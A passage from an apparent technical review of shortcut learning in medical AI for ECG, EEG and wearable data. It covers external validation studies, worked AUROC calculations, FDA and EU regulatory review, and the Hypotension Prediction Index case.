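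0.40 × 0.905 + 0.60 × 0.725 ≈ 0.80.

The researchers first apply the original hospital's weights to the new figures, which gives 0.75 × 0.905 + 0.25 × 0.725 = 0.86. So 0.06 of the drop comes from milder disease. They then relabel a sample and find that 10% of the people recorded as ill, in both groups, are actually healthy. The model ranks such a person above another healthy person only half the time. For severe disease, a model that was still right 95% of the time would appear to score

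0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.905,

which is exactly what the researchers measured. The same calculation for mild disease gives 0.725. Wrong labels therefore explain the remaining 0.04, and nothing is left for a shortcut to explain.

In real data, both healthy and ill people may differ between hospitals, and a group such as "mild disease" may still vary in severity. If part of the drop remains after these checks and occurs mainly on one device, researchers have good reason to test whether the model is using that device as a cue. If the drop is the same on every device, differences in labels or patients are a more likely cause.

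The causes can also cancel each other out. If patients at a new hospital have more severe disease, which is easier to detect, this may offset the loss of a shortcut and leave the overall AUROC unchanged. Researchers should therefore compare the groups even when the overall score doesn't drop.

### Hidden hospitals in competitions

Competitions provide some of the best external tests, because the organisers keep the test data private and run each team's finished program on them. *The Future AI in Healthcare* (2020) describes the results of the 2019 PhysioNet Challenge, in which teams predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital records. The teams had seen data from two of the three test hospitals but none from the third. Among the top 70 competitors, neither ranking nor score at the first two hospitals correlated with performance at the third. These competitors' scores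 may have been close together, which would make any correlation harder to find. Still, picking the winner at the first two hospitals would not have been a good way to choose a model for the third.

The task in the next year's competition was to make diagnoses from 12-lead ECGs. According to *Analysis of an adaptive lead weighted ResNet for multiclass classification* (2021), 10,000 of the 16,630 hidden ECGs came from an undisclosed American institution and were sampled at 300 Hz, a rate that was rare in the training data. The other 6,630 came from two places that had also supplied training data, so a single score over the whole set mixes external and internal validation.

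In the 2025 competition on Chagas disease, scores also fell from one hidden source to the next. Prevalence can't explain the fall, because about 2% of the recordings in every hidden source came from infected people. But small differences between teams mean little. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* reports that in the source closest to national screening, the third-ranked team found 12.9% of the infected people and the winner found 12.5%, a difference of about one person.

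### Seizure detectors on continuous recordings

Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test for EEG in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection*. They applied 28 finished algorithms to 4,360 hours of recordings from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre, in which three specialists had marked 398 seizures. An algorithm got credit for a seizure if its alarm overlapped at all with the period from 30 seconds before the seizure to 60 seconds after it.

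The best algorithm had an F1 score of 32%. It found 37% of the seizures, and 29% of its alarms were correct. Most developers had reported much higher scores on data of their own choosing:

| Algorithm | F1 reported by its developers | F1 on the Danish data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 68% | 30% |
| Channel-adaptive classifier | 78% | 7% |
| Random forest | 80% | 5% |
| ConvNet | 80–90% | 3% |
| SeizUnet | 9% | 11% |

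The developers had used different datasets and, in many cases, probably different scoring rules, so failed generalisation may not account for the whole gap. Results on further datasets help to explain it. The eventNet algorithm, trained on American data, reached an F1 of 53% on an Italian dataset from Siena, 22% on a Belgian one and 14% on the Danish one, none of which had been used to train it. The Siena dataset contains selected recordings with a high proportion of seizures, whereas the other two contain continuous hospital recordings.

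Keeping only the recordings around seizures can greatly raise an algorithm's F1 without making it any better at recognising seizures. On the Danish data, eventNet found 60% of the seizures and raised about 20 false alarms a day. The patients had about 2.2 seizures a day, so it found about 1.3 of them, and only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. If someone kept just one hour of recording around each seizure, 24 hours of recording would contain 24 seizures. At the same rates, eventNet would find about 14 of them and still raise about 20 false alarms, so 42% of its alarms would be correct and its F1 would rise from 11% to 49%.

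Prevalence is only part of the explanation. In 15 of the 65 patients, none of the top five algorithms detected a single seizure correctly, which suggests that some patients' seizures look unlike those in the training data. The seizures that most algorithms missed were also shorter, with a median of 48 seconds compared with 118 for those that were easy to detect. For 91% of false alarms, fewer than a quarter of the algorithms made the same mistake. They would have agreed more often if one artifact in the Danish recordings had caused false alarms in all of them.

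Dan and colleagues used recordings from one centre and one type of amplifier, so their test doesn't show how the algorithms would rank elsewhere. The ranking was similar on the Belgian data, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but the correlation was only 0.54 on a dataset that contains only seizure events. A developer who wants to predict performance on continuous hospital recordings should therefore test on other continuous recordings, even if selected excerpts are easier to get.

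### Depression from phones and wristbands

With wearable sensors, the population can change while the device stays the same. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covers students at one American university for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. The students wore Fitbit wristbands, and an app recorded their location, calls, phone use and nearby Bluetooth devices. The researchers tested 18 algorithms for detecting at least mild symptoms of depression, as measured by questionnaires. Eight were general methods designed to help models cope with new data. The researchers trained the algorithms on some years and tested them on others, and concluded that they could barely generalise. The best algorithm, which the researchers had developed themselves, improved balanced accuracy by 15.9% over the baseline, but they described it as far from practical use.

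The pandemic is an obvious reason for the failure. In 2020 and 2021 the students took about half as many steps a day as before. A model that had learned from 2018 data to associate staying at home with depression would be applied in 2020 to a whole campus staying at home. Low mobility was a shortcut if it predicted depression only because healthy students normally went to class. It could also be a real symptom that the lockdown made hard to detect.

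Behaviour was only weakly linked to depression. Even the strongest features, sleep duration and unlocking the phone at night, had correlations only slightly above 0.1 in absolute value. A model trained on such weak features may do poorly in any year, so a low score in a new year doesn't necessarily mean that performance dropped. Showing a drop requires comparing that score with the model's score on new people from the year it was trained on.

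Some students also took part in more than one year, so the four years contain 705 student-years but only 497 different students. If researchers hold out a year but leave returning students in both the training and test sets, the model may recognise some of them. Xu and colleagues therefore treat new years with the same people and with different people as separate tasks. In *GLOBEM*, a related study across several institutions, Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that differences between individuals may be the most important obstacle. If so, a second university using the same wristband could be as hard a test as a new device.

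### Foundation models

Foundation models are trained on many more recordings, so developers hope that they will work better on data from new sources. Some EEG evidence supports this. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models on 58 datasets and found that larger models and those pretrained on more datasets tended to rank higher. However, a foundation model that ranks above others may still not beat simpler methods. In *EEG-Bench*, Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues (2025) tested 11 diagnostic tasks on 14 datasets and found that simpler models often remained competitive, particularly when the clinical data differed from the training data. This result is a good reason to include a simple model in every external test, as *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026) does by comparing 30 foundation models with 25 conventionally trained ones.

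For ECGs, *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) reports results for eight models given only lead I, which runs between the two arms and is the lead that a smartwatch typically records. On the full set of PTB-XL labels, the study's new model reached an AUROC of 0.76, two others reached 0.73 and 0.66, and the remaining five scored between 0.51 and 0.54, close to guessing. Scores this low can occur without shortcut learning. A model trained on 12 leads may depend on chest leads that a watch doesn't have, and some diagnoses are hard to see in lead I. Labels also matter, since several of these models did much better on CODE-15% with the same single lead, including one that scored 0.95 there and 0.66 on PTB-XL.

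A study can test models on many datasets without validating them externally. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) compares eight models on 26 tasks from 12 datasets, and *FOUND-AF* (Peimankar, 2026) compares nine on four atrial fibrillation datasets. *FOUND-AF* keeps each foundation model fixed and trains a classifier on its output. Its cross-validation keeps each recording on one side of the split, which prevents leakage between segments of the same recording. But if the classifier trains on other recordings from the dataset it is tested on, it can still learn that dataset's peculiarities. Testing transfer would require training the classifier on three of the datasets and testing it on the fourth.

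Even a real external test can overstate how well a model generalizes. *Fine-tuning an ECG Foundation Model to Predict Coronary CT Angiography Outcomes* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.732 for narrowed heart arteries in internal validation and 0.694 on external data, and calls the performance stable. The external predictions combined five networks, but in cross-validation each patient's prediction normally comes from a single network. Combining networks usually improves the score, so the drop in a like-for-like comparison may be larger than 0.038.

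### Estimating the drop without outside data

Many developers have no data from a second hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to estimate a model's external performance from internal data alone. They tried it on 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, covering X-rays, CT scans, ECGs, lung sounds and doctors' notes.

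The method tries to destroy the medical information in each recording and keep the marks of how it was made. For an ECG, the researchers shuffle the voltages within each lead into a random order, and use a new order every time the recording comes up in training. The heartbeats disappear, but each lead still contains the same set of values, so its average, its range and the share of high and low voltages stay the same. They then train a new model on the shuffled recordings. If it still predicts the diagnosis, they attribute its success to acquisition bias, meaning differences in how ill and healthy people's data were collected. The estimate for a new hospital is

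estimated AUROC = ordinary AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5.

The 0.5 is there because a shuffled model that only guesses should lead to no correction. The table gives four of the comparisons. The researchers rounded the figures after calculating the estimates, so the estimates for chest X-rays and lung sounds are 0.01 higher than the formula gives with the rounded values:

| Training data | Ordinary AUROC | Shuffled AUROC | Estimate for a new source | Actual AUROC at a new source |
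|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from Boston | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CT scans for lung scarring | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| ECGs from PTB-XL | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Ordinary testing overestimated the external AUROC by 0.20 on average, with individual overestimates ranging from 0.02 to 0.37. The abstract's "up to 20% on average" refers to this average, not a maximum. The corrected estimate was 0.04 too low on average, and it was closer to the external AUROC than the ordinary score in eight of 11 comparisons.

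The ECG estimate was the least accurate. It was 0.18 too low, barely closer to the true value than the ordinary score, which was about 0.20 too high. The likely reason is that shuffling preserves real signs of heart disease. The model had to recognise conduction disturbances and hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Thick muscle often produces larger voltages, and a wide QRS complex changes how many samples lie far from the baseline. Both effects remain after shuffling, so the method counts them as bias. The researchers' own check supports this explanation. They tested the models trained on shuffled data on shuffled data from outside sources, where pure acquisition bias should be useless. The average AUROC was 0.52, but ECGs had the highest, at 0.60.

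The method also misses cues that depend on the order of the values. Mains hum of equal strength gives almost the same set of voltages at 50 Hz as at 60 Hz, so shuffling hides the difference. A model that used this difference to identify the country would get too high an estimate. Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the estimate is not a guaranteed lower limit. The subtraction also assumes that the ordinary model relies on the bias as much as the shuffled one does, but a model with clear heartbeats to learn from may hardly use it.

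The actual ECG result is uncertain too. The outside data came from 157 patients in Nizhny Novgorod, Russia, only 15 of them without hypertrophy, and the confidence interval for the AUROC ran from 0.62 to 0.79. All 157 had at least one of the two conditions, so the case mix could explain part of the drop. For ECGs, a high score after shuffling is best treated as a reason to look for a cue, for instance by comparing voltage ranges between devices, but it is a poor substitute for outside data.

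### When a flawed model passes

External validation can expose a shortcut only if the link between the cue and the diagnosis changes. Suppose a second hospital also uses device A for check-ups and device B on its cardiology ward. The rule that everyone on device B is ill would reach an AUROC of 0.75 there, the same as in training. The test would miss the shortcut even though the patients, staff and city are new.

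ECGs from different countries may still come from the same manufacturer's machines, which is easy to overlook. The German PTB-XL recordings and the Russian ones in the test by Ong Ly and colleagues both came from Schiller machines. If a model relied on something in Schiller's signal processing, the Russian test might not reveal it. Checking for this would require a second test on ECGs from another manufacturer, with enough ill and healthy people on each machine.

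Hospitals can also share a protocol. In *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, the three external sites supplied no training data, but each belonged to one of the three health systems that had. The condition was present in 8.71% of the internal validation group and 8.72% of the external one. Sites in one health system may buy the same machines, use the same software and send similar patients for ultrasound. The test is good evidence that the model works at other sites in these systems, but weaker evidence that it works at a hospital with different equipment or referral habits.

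Validation studies can reuse the same case-selection rule even when everything else differs, as several validations of the Hypotension Prediction Index did. Testing at another hospital would not have helped, because the same rule would have removed the difficult cases there too.

A model can also score well at a new site while relying partly on a cue. In the PhysioTRACE comparisons, scores on outside data did not show how much a model relied on provenance. Before an external test, researchers should therefore tabulate diagnosis against device, site and date for the new data, as they did for the training data. If the two tables look alike, researchers can reweight the new recordings to break the link between diagnosis and these variables. If one device recorded only ill people at both hospitals, they can find a third source of data instead.

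## What regulatory review asks, catches and misses

Before selling diagnostic software in the United States, a company usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA reviewers can demand details that outside researchers rarely get, such as every rule used to exclude patients from a validation study. A hospital might therefore treat authorisation as evidence that a model has not learned a shortcut, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the company had to test, and the public files show only part of this.

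### De Novo and 510(k)

According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, some software that advises health professionals and lets them check the basis for its advice is exempt from authorisation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses a signal from the patient, so diagnostic models for ECGs and EEGs normally count as medical devices.

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A new kind of device starts in class III, the highest, which normally requires premarket approval, the most demanding form of review. The De Novo route lets a company ask for class I or II instead. Under the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), the company has to show that general controls, alone or with special controls, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. General controls apply to nearly all devices and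 include registration and the reporting of injuries. Special controls apply to one type of device and can include particular tests or warnings.

Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, other companies can use the new device as a predicate, an existing device to which they compare their own in a 510(k) submission. They must show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. Many 510(k) submissions need no new clinical study.

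The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for De Novo decisions, but the public document for a 510(k) clearance is often a few pages that the company wrote. The gaps in public summaries can be large. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA files, looked at the De Novo file for a device that warns of unstable circulation and found neither the number of patients in the training data nor an explanation of how the developers had labelled them. Reviewers also see confidential material, so a gap in the public summary doesn't show that they overlooked something.

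### The FDA's decision on the Hypotension Prediction Index

Edwards Lifesciences submitted the Hypotension Prediction Index as a De Novo request in September 2016, and the FDA granted it in March 2018 under the number DEN160044. The decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software*, describes two validation groups. One came from the company's own archive of surgical patients at sites around the world, the other from a university hospital. These are the results at the alarm threshold of 85:

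| | Company archive | University hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 52 | 204 |
| Hypotensive events | 1,058 | 1,923 |
| Non-events | 521 | 3,731 |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 65.8% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Positive results that were correct | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The summary doesn't explain how the developers chose the non-events. It also doesn't report how well the current MAP performed, so a reader can't tell whether the index was better than the MAP already shown on the monitor. A specificity of over 99% is the kind of result that later made Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspect that the developers had left out the difficult cases. The public file doesn't establish whether the summary's two groups were selected by the rule that Enevoldsen and Vistisen criticised, or whether reviewers knew of that rule.

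A careful reader could still have found reasons for doubt in the published numbers. The company's labelling for the device includes a second table for the same 52 patients, showing how often hypotension followed each value of the index and how soon:

| Index | Followed by hypotension | Median time until hypotension |
|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 14.2% | 8.0 minutes |
| 50–54 | 43.4% | 7.7 minutes |
| 85–89 | 92.9% | 4.0 minutes |
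| 90–94 | 95.8% | 3.7 minutes |
| 95–99 | 97.6% | 1.3 minutes |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the first table. If 99.9% of positive results above 85 were correct, the figures for the three highest bands should average about 99.9%, but none exceeds 97.6%. Readings of exactly 100 can't make up the difference, because the monitor shows 100 when the patient is already hypotensive. The two tables must therefore use different readings or different definitions, and the summary doesn't state which. The first table may cover only selected events and non-events, and the second may cover more of the recording.

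According to the label, an index above 85 means a high likelihood of hypotension within 15 minutes, but half of the events that followed a reading of 95 to 99 began within 1.3 minutes. Given this table, it is unsurprising that Rellum and colleagues later found an average warning of about two and a half minutes.

The confidence intervals are too narrow. The summary gives the sensitivity in the first group as 83.7%, with an interval from 81.5 to 86.0%. That is what the standard formula gives if all 1,058 events are independent:

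1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 1,058) ≈ 0.022.

But these events came from 52 patients, about 20 each. If all the events in each patient had the same result, the interval would extend about 10 points on either side instead of two. The actual margin is somewhere between those two figures.

Prevalence also inflates the share of correct alarms, since two thirds of the examples in the first group were events. Suppose hypotension follows one reading in 20 in ordinary surgery. Among 1,000 readings, the index would flag 33 of the 50 that precede hypotension, using the sensitivity from the university hospital. At a specificity of 99.4%, it would also flag about six of the other 950, so about 85% of its warnings would be correct. In later studies, only 31 to 32% of the basic alarm's warnings were correct. With the same 33 correct warnings, that share would require about 70 false alarms among the 950 readings,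 or a specificity of about 93%. The comparison is rough because the later studies counted alarms instead of readings, but it suggests that prevalence alone does not explain the gap and that the specificity in the file was higher than the index would achieve in everyday use.

### What the FDA required of the index

The main risk the FDA weighed against the index's benefits was that an anaesthetist relying on a false alarm would give too much fluid or an unneeded drug to raise blood pressure. Only 23 of the 4,252 non-events in the two validation groups had set off an alarm, but non-events with fairly low pressure had been deleted, and that selection would make false alarms look rare.

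Reviewers authorised the index only for patients in the operating room, and the label warns doctors not to base treatment on it alone. The company also had to test whether users understood this. In a simulation with 15 clinicians, at least 80% agreed or strongly agreed with each item on the test. The FDA rated the software as a moderate concern because other vital signs would be available if it failed. One of those vital signs is MAP, which is also the obvious measure to compare the index with.

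The special controls apply to every later device of the same type. They require companies to:

- validate the algorithm on an independent dataset;
- use clinical data that represent the intended patients, and fully describe and justify any selection criteria;
- show that the output stays consistent across the expected range of data sources and signal quality;
- report sensitivity, specificity and the shares of correct positive and negative results, both as percentages and as numbers of cases;
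- state in the label how long before the event a warning comes.

The requirement to justify selection criteria addresses the central issue in the dispute over the index. A reviewer who learned that every non-event had a MAP above 75 could have asked the company to restore the excluded patients. The requirement for independent data would not have helped, because a company can apply the same selection rule to new patients. Nothing in the list requires a comparison with MAP or any other simple measurement.

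### How one clearance builds on another

After the De Novo decision, Edwards could extend the index by comparing new versions with earlier ones. In 2019 the FDA cleared it for nonsurgical patients, ending a 14-month restriction to the operating room. The public summary in Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index* mentions clinical data showing that the index works as well in these patients as in surgical ones, but gives no figures.

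In June 2023 the FDA (2023) cleared a version that lets doctors set the pressure that counts as hypotension anywhere from 55 to 85 mmHg, instead of the fixed 65. The core algorithm and its original settings did not change. The company tested the new settings on clinical data and concluded that they did not harm safety or effectiveness. This public summary also has no performance figures. Enevoldsen and Vistisen had published their criticism the year before, but the summary does not mention case selection or a comparison with MAP.

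In a 510(k), reviewers check whether the new version is as good as the old one. The new version can pass even if neither does better than a MAP alarm, and once cleared it can serve as a predicate for the next version. A fault in the first validation can therefore persist even when every later comparison is correct.

In May 2025 the FDA cleared another Edwards product under the same regulation, an index that predicts high blood pressure. According to Innolitics, one of the rules for labelling its training data involved a rise in MAP of more than 20% when the current MAP was already above 95. Because this rule uses the current MAP to define the target, a model can perform much better just by reading that value, so a comparison with the current MAP would be particularly useful. *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (FDA,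 2022) made the special controls part of the permanent regulations, but they still do not require this comparison.

### Two ECG devices

The files for newer ECG software describe much larger tests. In September 2023 the FDA cleared a model from Anumana that detects a weakly pumping heart from a 12-lead ECG. Innolitics reports that the developers used data from 93,722 Mayo Clinic patients and set 30% of them aside for internal testing. For each patient, they took the earliest ultrasound scan done within two weeks of an ECG and paired it with the ECG closest in time. A heart counted as weak if it ejected 40% or less of its blood.

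Two features of this design reduce the risk of a shortcut. Each patient supplied one pair, so no patient could appear on both sides of the split. Every patient also had an ultrasound scan, so the comparison group came from the same clinic rather than, for instance, a health check in another country. The model could still have picked up a cue from a device used mainly on heart failure wards, and a test on other Mayo patients would not reveal this.

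The external test is better suited to finding such a cue. Healio's *AI-powered device to identify low LV ejection fraction gains FDA 510(k) clearance* (2023), which draws on a company release, describes a retrospective study of 16,000 patients at several sites, over 60 times as many as in the two groups for the Hypotension Prediction Index. The number of patients doesn't show whether the ECG machine was correlated with the diagnosis in the same way at the new sites. A hospital considering the software should therefore ask for the number of patients with low ejection fraction and the test results for each ECG manufacturer.

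A similar product looks for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. Innolitics' *ECG-AI Cardiac Amyloidosis (CA) 12-Lead Algorithm (1040)* describes a retrospective validation on 25,525 patient records from four sites. All the patients had signs or symptoms consistent with the disease, which makes the test harder and more realistic than one with healthy volunteers. For training, the developers chose comparison patients by propensity matching, which uses recorded facts such as age and sex to estimate how likely each person is to be a case, then pairs each case with a comparison patient who has a similar estimate. Matching weakens any cue that comes from those facts, but not cues from the ECG machine or the recording date unless the developers include these in the estimate.

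### Planned changes to a model

A predetermined change control plan sets out which changes a company intends to make to its device, how it will test them and what result will count as a pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. According to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025), the FDA issued guidance on these plans in December 2024 and the current final version in August 2025.

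Anumana's heart failure model has had such a plan since a further clearance in 2025. Innolitics reports that each update must go through a retrospective study at several centres, with at least 20% new data. To pass, the update must match or exceed the previous version in both sensitivity and specificity.

The new data are a useful requirement, because they can include machines that hospitals have bought since the last test. But an overall score can hide a failure on them. Suppose the old version had a sensitivity of 85%. An update detects 87% of the ill patients in the familiar data, which make up 80% of the test, and 78% in the new data:

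0.80 × 0.87 + 0.20 × 0.78 ≈ 0.852.

The update passes, although it misses far more patients in the recordings that best represent current practice. A separate minimum for the new data would make such an update fail, and the full plan may contain one. Reusing 80% of the test data also lets developers adapt the model to those cases over several updates.

### What the FDA's draft guidance would bring to light

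The FDA describes shortcut learning quite precisely in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, its January 2025 draft guidance on what companies should submit for devices that use AI. The agency warns that models can learn features peculiar to a scanner, a clinical site or a group of patients instead of the disease. In one of its examples, the same instrument recorded every ill patient in the dataset. The agency adds that such a correlation is particularly hard to find if the test data contain it too.

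In machine-learning papers, "validation" often refers to the data developers use to tune a model or choose its best version. The FDA guidance reserves the word for evidence that the finished device meets its users' needs, and asks companies not to use the word for tuning. Anyone comparing a paper with an FDA file should check which meaning applies.

Several recommendations correspond to checks described earlier:

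| Recommendation | What it could expose | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Take test data from sites that supplied no development data | Reliance on one hospital's machines or procedures | A cue that goes with the diagnosis at the new sites too |
| Report results by site and by recording equipment | A failure on one kind of machine | A failure on a machine that recorded few ill patients |
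| Justify every exclusion from the test data | Deletion of difficult cases | Selection that happened before the company received the data |
| Keep the test data away from the developers | Tuning to the test set | A cue present in both datasets |
| Test foreseeable changes in the input, where the risk justifies it | Reliance on a filter setting or on mains hum | A cue that nobody thought of changing |

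The third recommendation might have made the biggest difference to the Hypotension Prediction Index. The FDA advises companies to process and select test data only in ways that match the device's real use. An operating-room monitor can't exclude patients whose mean arterial pressure is between 65 and 75 mmHg, so a company following this advice would have had to include them in its test data.

The advice on equipment is weaker than it looks because the FDA expects only "reasonable numbers" of patients in each subgroup, not necessarily enough for a statistically reliable result, unless a company makes a specific claim about that subgroup. With only 20 ill patients on one machine, a drop in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.75 could easily be mistaken for chance.

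The FDA also suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Three sites are much better than one, but all three can share the same association between recording machine and diagnosis. In the draft, the FDA asks companies to describe the equipment and the patients, so reviewers could request a table of diagnoses by machine at each site, but it doesn't specifically ask for one.

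Its main sections also contain no request for companies to compare a model with the simplest measurement it could be copying, or to test it on data where the link between device and diagnosis is reversed. The FDA generally does not require a plan for monitoring the model after 510(k) clearance unless the special controls for that device type include one.

The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put it on its list of lower priorities for the 2026 fiscal year. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

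### Surveys and recalls

Reviews covering many devices suggest that strong clinical evidence is uncommon. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined 903 devices. About 56% of the public summaries reported a clinical performance study. Of those studies, about 8% were prospective (planned before the data were collected) and about 2% were randomised. Most of the devices analyse medical images, so the figures may not hold for ECG and EEG software. The figures also reflect only the public documents, which may contain less than the companies submitted.

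A prospective study doesn't necessarily protect against a shortcut, because the cue may accompany the diagnosis in the study just as it did in the training data. But researchers have to decide whom to include before they know the outcome, which would have prevented them from selecting non-events based on what happened later.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) found that 60 of 950 FDA-authorised devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Ordinary software faults and other problems can also produce such errors, so these figures do not show how often shortcuts reach patients.

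The absence of a recall is weak evidence that a model is sound. Users notice a software crash at once, but when a model misses somewhat more patients with weak hearts on one brand of ECG machine, each miss looks like an ordinary mistake. Someone has to compare error rates between machines to see the pattern.

### Blood pressure as wellness or as medicine

Wearables can avoid device review if their makers sell them for general wellness. Blood pressure is hard to classify under this rule because the same number can be used to track fitness or to detect hypertension. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, whose wristband estimated blood pressure from the pulse. The company regarded the feature as a wellness product, but the FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, which would make the feature an unauthorised medical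 device.

The agency loosened its guidance on general wellness products in January 2026. A wearable that estimates blood pressure with light can now count as a wellness product if its maker intends the result only for wellness and makes no claim to diagnose or treat disease. The maker must not present it as a substitute for an authorised device, and the wearable must not prompt users towards a particular treatment. Values that resemble clinical readings need validation.

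Whether a product counts as a wellness product or a medical device depends mainly on what its maker claims and how it displays its results. A wristband that mostly repeats its last calibration reading will do so in either category, but a medical device has to go through review, where someone may ask for a test that reveals the problem. In draft guidance, the FDA suggests that devices needing periodic recalibration may require a study of their stability over time and another of how well they track changes, which a device that repeats the cuff reading would fail.

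### Review in the European Union

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 places software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four main classes, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, then assesses the manufacturer's evidence. The manufacturer must keep collecting evidence after the product goes on sale.

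Outsiders may learn less about a European device than about an American one. The EU regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so most ECG and EEG software is exempt. A researcher might have no published numbers for repeating, on one of these exempt products, the calculations done on the Hypotension Prediction Index.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in medical devices that need a notified body's assessment, including several directly relevant to shortcut learning. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could affect people's health, and take measures against them. The data must suit the geographical and practical setting where the system will be used. Developers must also document how they collected and prepared the data, and the system must be accurate and robust.

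An assessor could use these duties to ask for a table of diagnoses by hospital and ECG machine, or a test with altered filter settings, but the Act requires neither. A developer could check the data for differences in age, sex and ethnicity, report that there were none, and never consider which ECG machines made the recordings. Much will depend on the technical standards that turn these general duties into specific tests.

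As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, to August 2028, and in December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply to them directly. Developers should check the text in force before planning around either date.

### Lighter or stricter review

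Delay can also harm patients, because if software detects weak hearts that doctors would otherwise miss, every month of review leaves some people undiagnosed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues on behalf of industry that poorly judged rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The comments respond to a discussion paper on generative AI that the FDA (2026) issued in August. The Chamber supports matching the required evidence to how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

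By that standard, the Hypotension Prediction Index deserved fairly light review, because it only advises and an anaesthetist is always present. The trials give little sign that it harmed patients, although they were too small to rule out modest harm. However, hospitals paid for a device that may do no better than an alarm they already had. The FDA reviews safety and effectiveness, not value for money, but a buyer could easily take the published AUROC as evidence of all three.

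RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He argues that these should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Some distinction makes technical sense, because a model that stays in one hospital doesn't have to work on another hospital's machines and should be tested on its own hospital's future patients. But its shortcuts can still fail when the hospital replaces a machine or moves a clinic, so the separate rules would have to cover those changes.

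Stricter review is easiest to justify when the extra check takes little work. Edwards already had the MAP at every reading because it needed MAP to define hypotension, so it could have calculated MAP's AUROC on the same cases with no new patients and in hardly any time. A company that has recorded site and machine could tabulate them against diagnosis with similarly little effort. Publishing both results would not reveal the model's design, which companies have a legitimate interest in keeping secret. Requiring a new prospective trial for every model would be much harder to justify, particularly for small companies and for rare diseases, where collecting a few hundred cases can take years.

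## Repairing the model and watching it in use

When a test shows that a model relies on a shortcut, its developers can collect better data, change the training, or limit where hospitals use the model. Collecting better data is the best remedy because it can break the link between cue and diagnosis even if nobody has identified the cue. Changes to training cost less, but many work only on cues that the developers can name. Hospitals that already use the model should restrict it or switch it off before the developers repair it.

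### Collecting better data

Every device should record every diagnosis in similar proportions. Patients and healthy people should also enrol during the same weeks, so that sensor wear, software updates and staff changes affect both groups equally.

Wong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CRCC*, describe a dataset in which only some sites did this. It contains resting EEGs from 827 people, about half of them with major depression. Most recordings come from the same type of 32-channel system.

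| Site | Healthy | With depression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 0 |
| 1 | 40 | 92 |
| 2 | 186 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 70 |
| 4 | 3 | 216 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 |

At site 5, the researchers alternated between recording patients and healthy people, under identical conditions. At site 1, collaborators recorded the patients first and the healthy people later. Wong and colleagues call this the traditional practice, and they kept site 1 in the dataset to study the effect of recording the groups separately. In their plots, the site 1 patients lie far from the rest of the data, and they attribute a simple network's high scores at that site to shortcuts.

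Five of the seven sites each recorded almost entirely one diagnosis, so having seven sites adds less variety than it might seem. If a developer trained on every site except site 1, a rule that gave each person the more common diagnosis at their site would be right for 662 of the 695 people, or 95%. Only the other 33 people are evidence against that rule. Adding another site with only patients would give the model one more site to memorise. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* similarly warns that recording on many devices reduces the risk only if the devices and diagnoses are balanced.

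Training on more sites can still help. When Wong and colleagues increased the number of training sites from two to six, balanced accuracy at site 1 rose steadily to about 70%. But each new site also added people, so the improvement could have come from the variety of sites, the larger number of people, or both.

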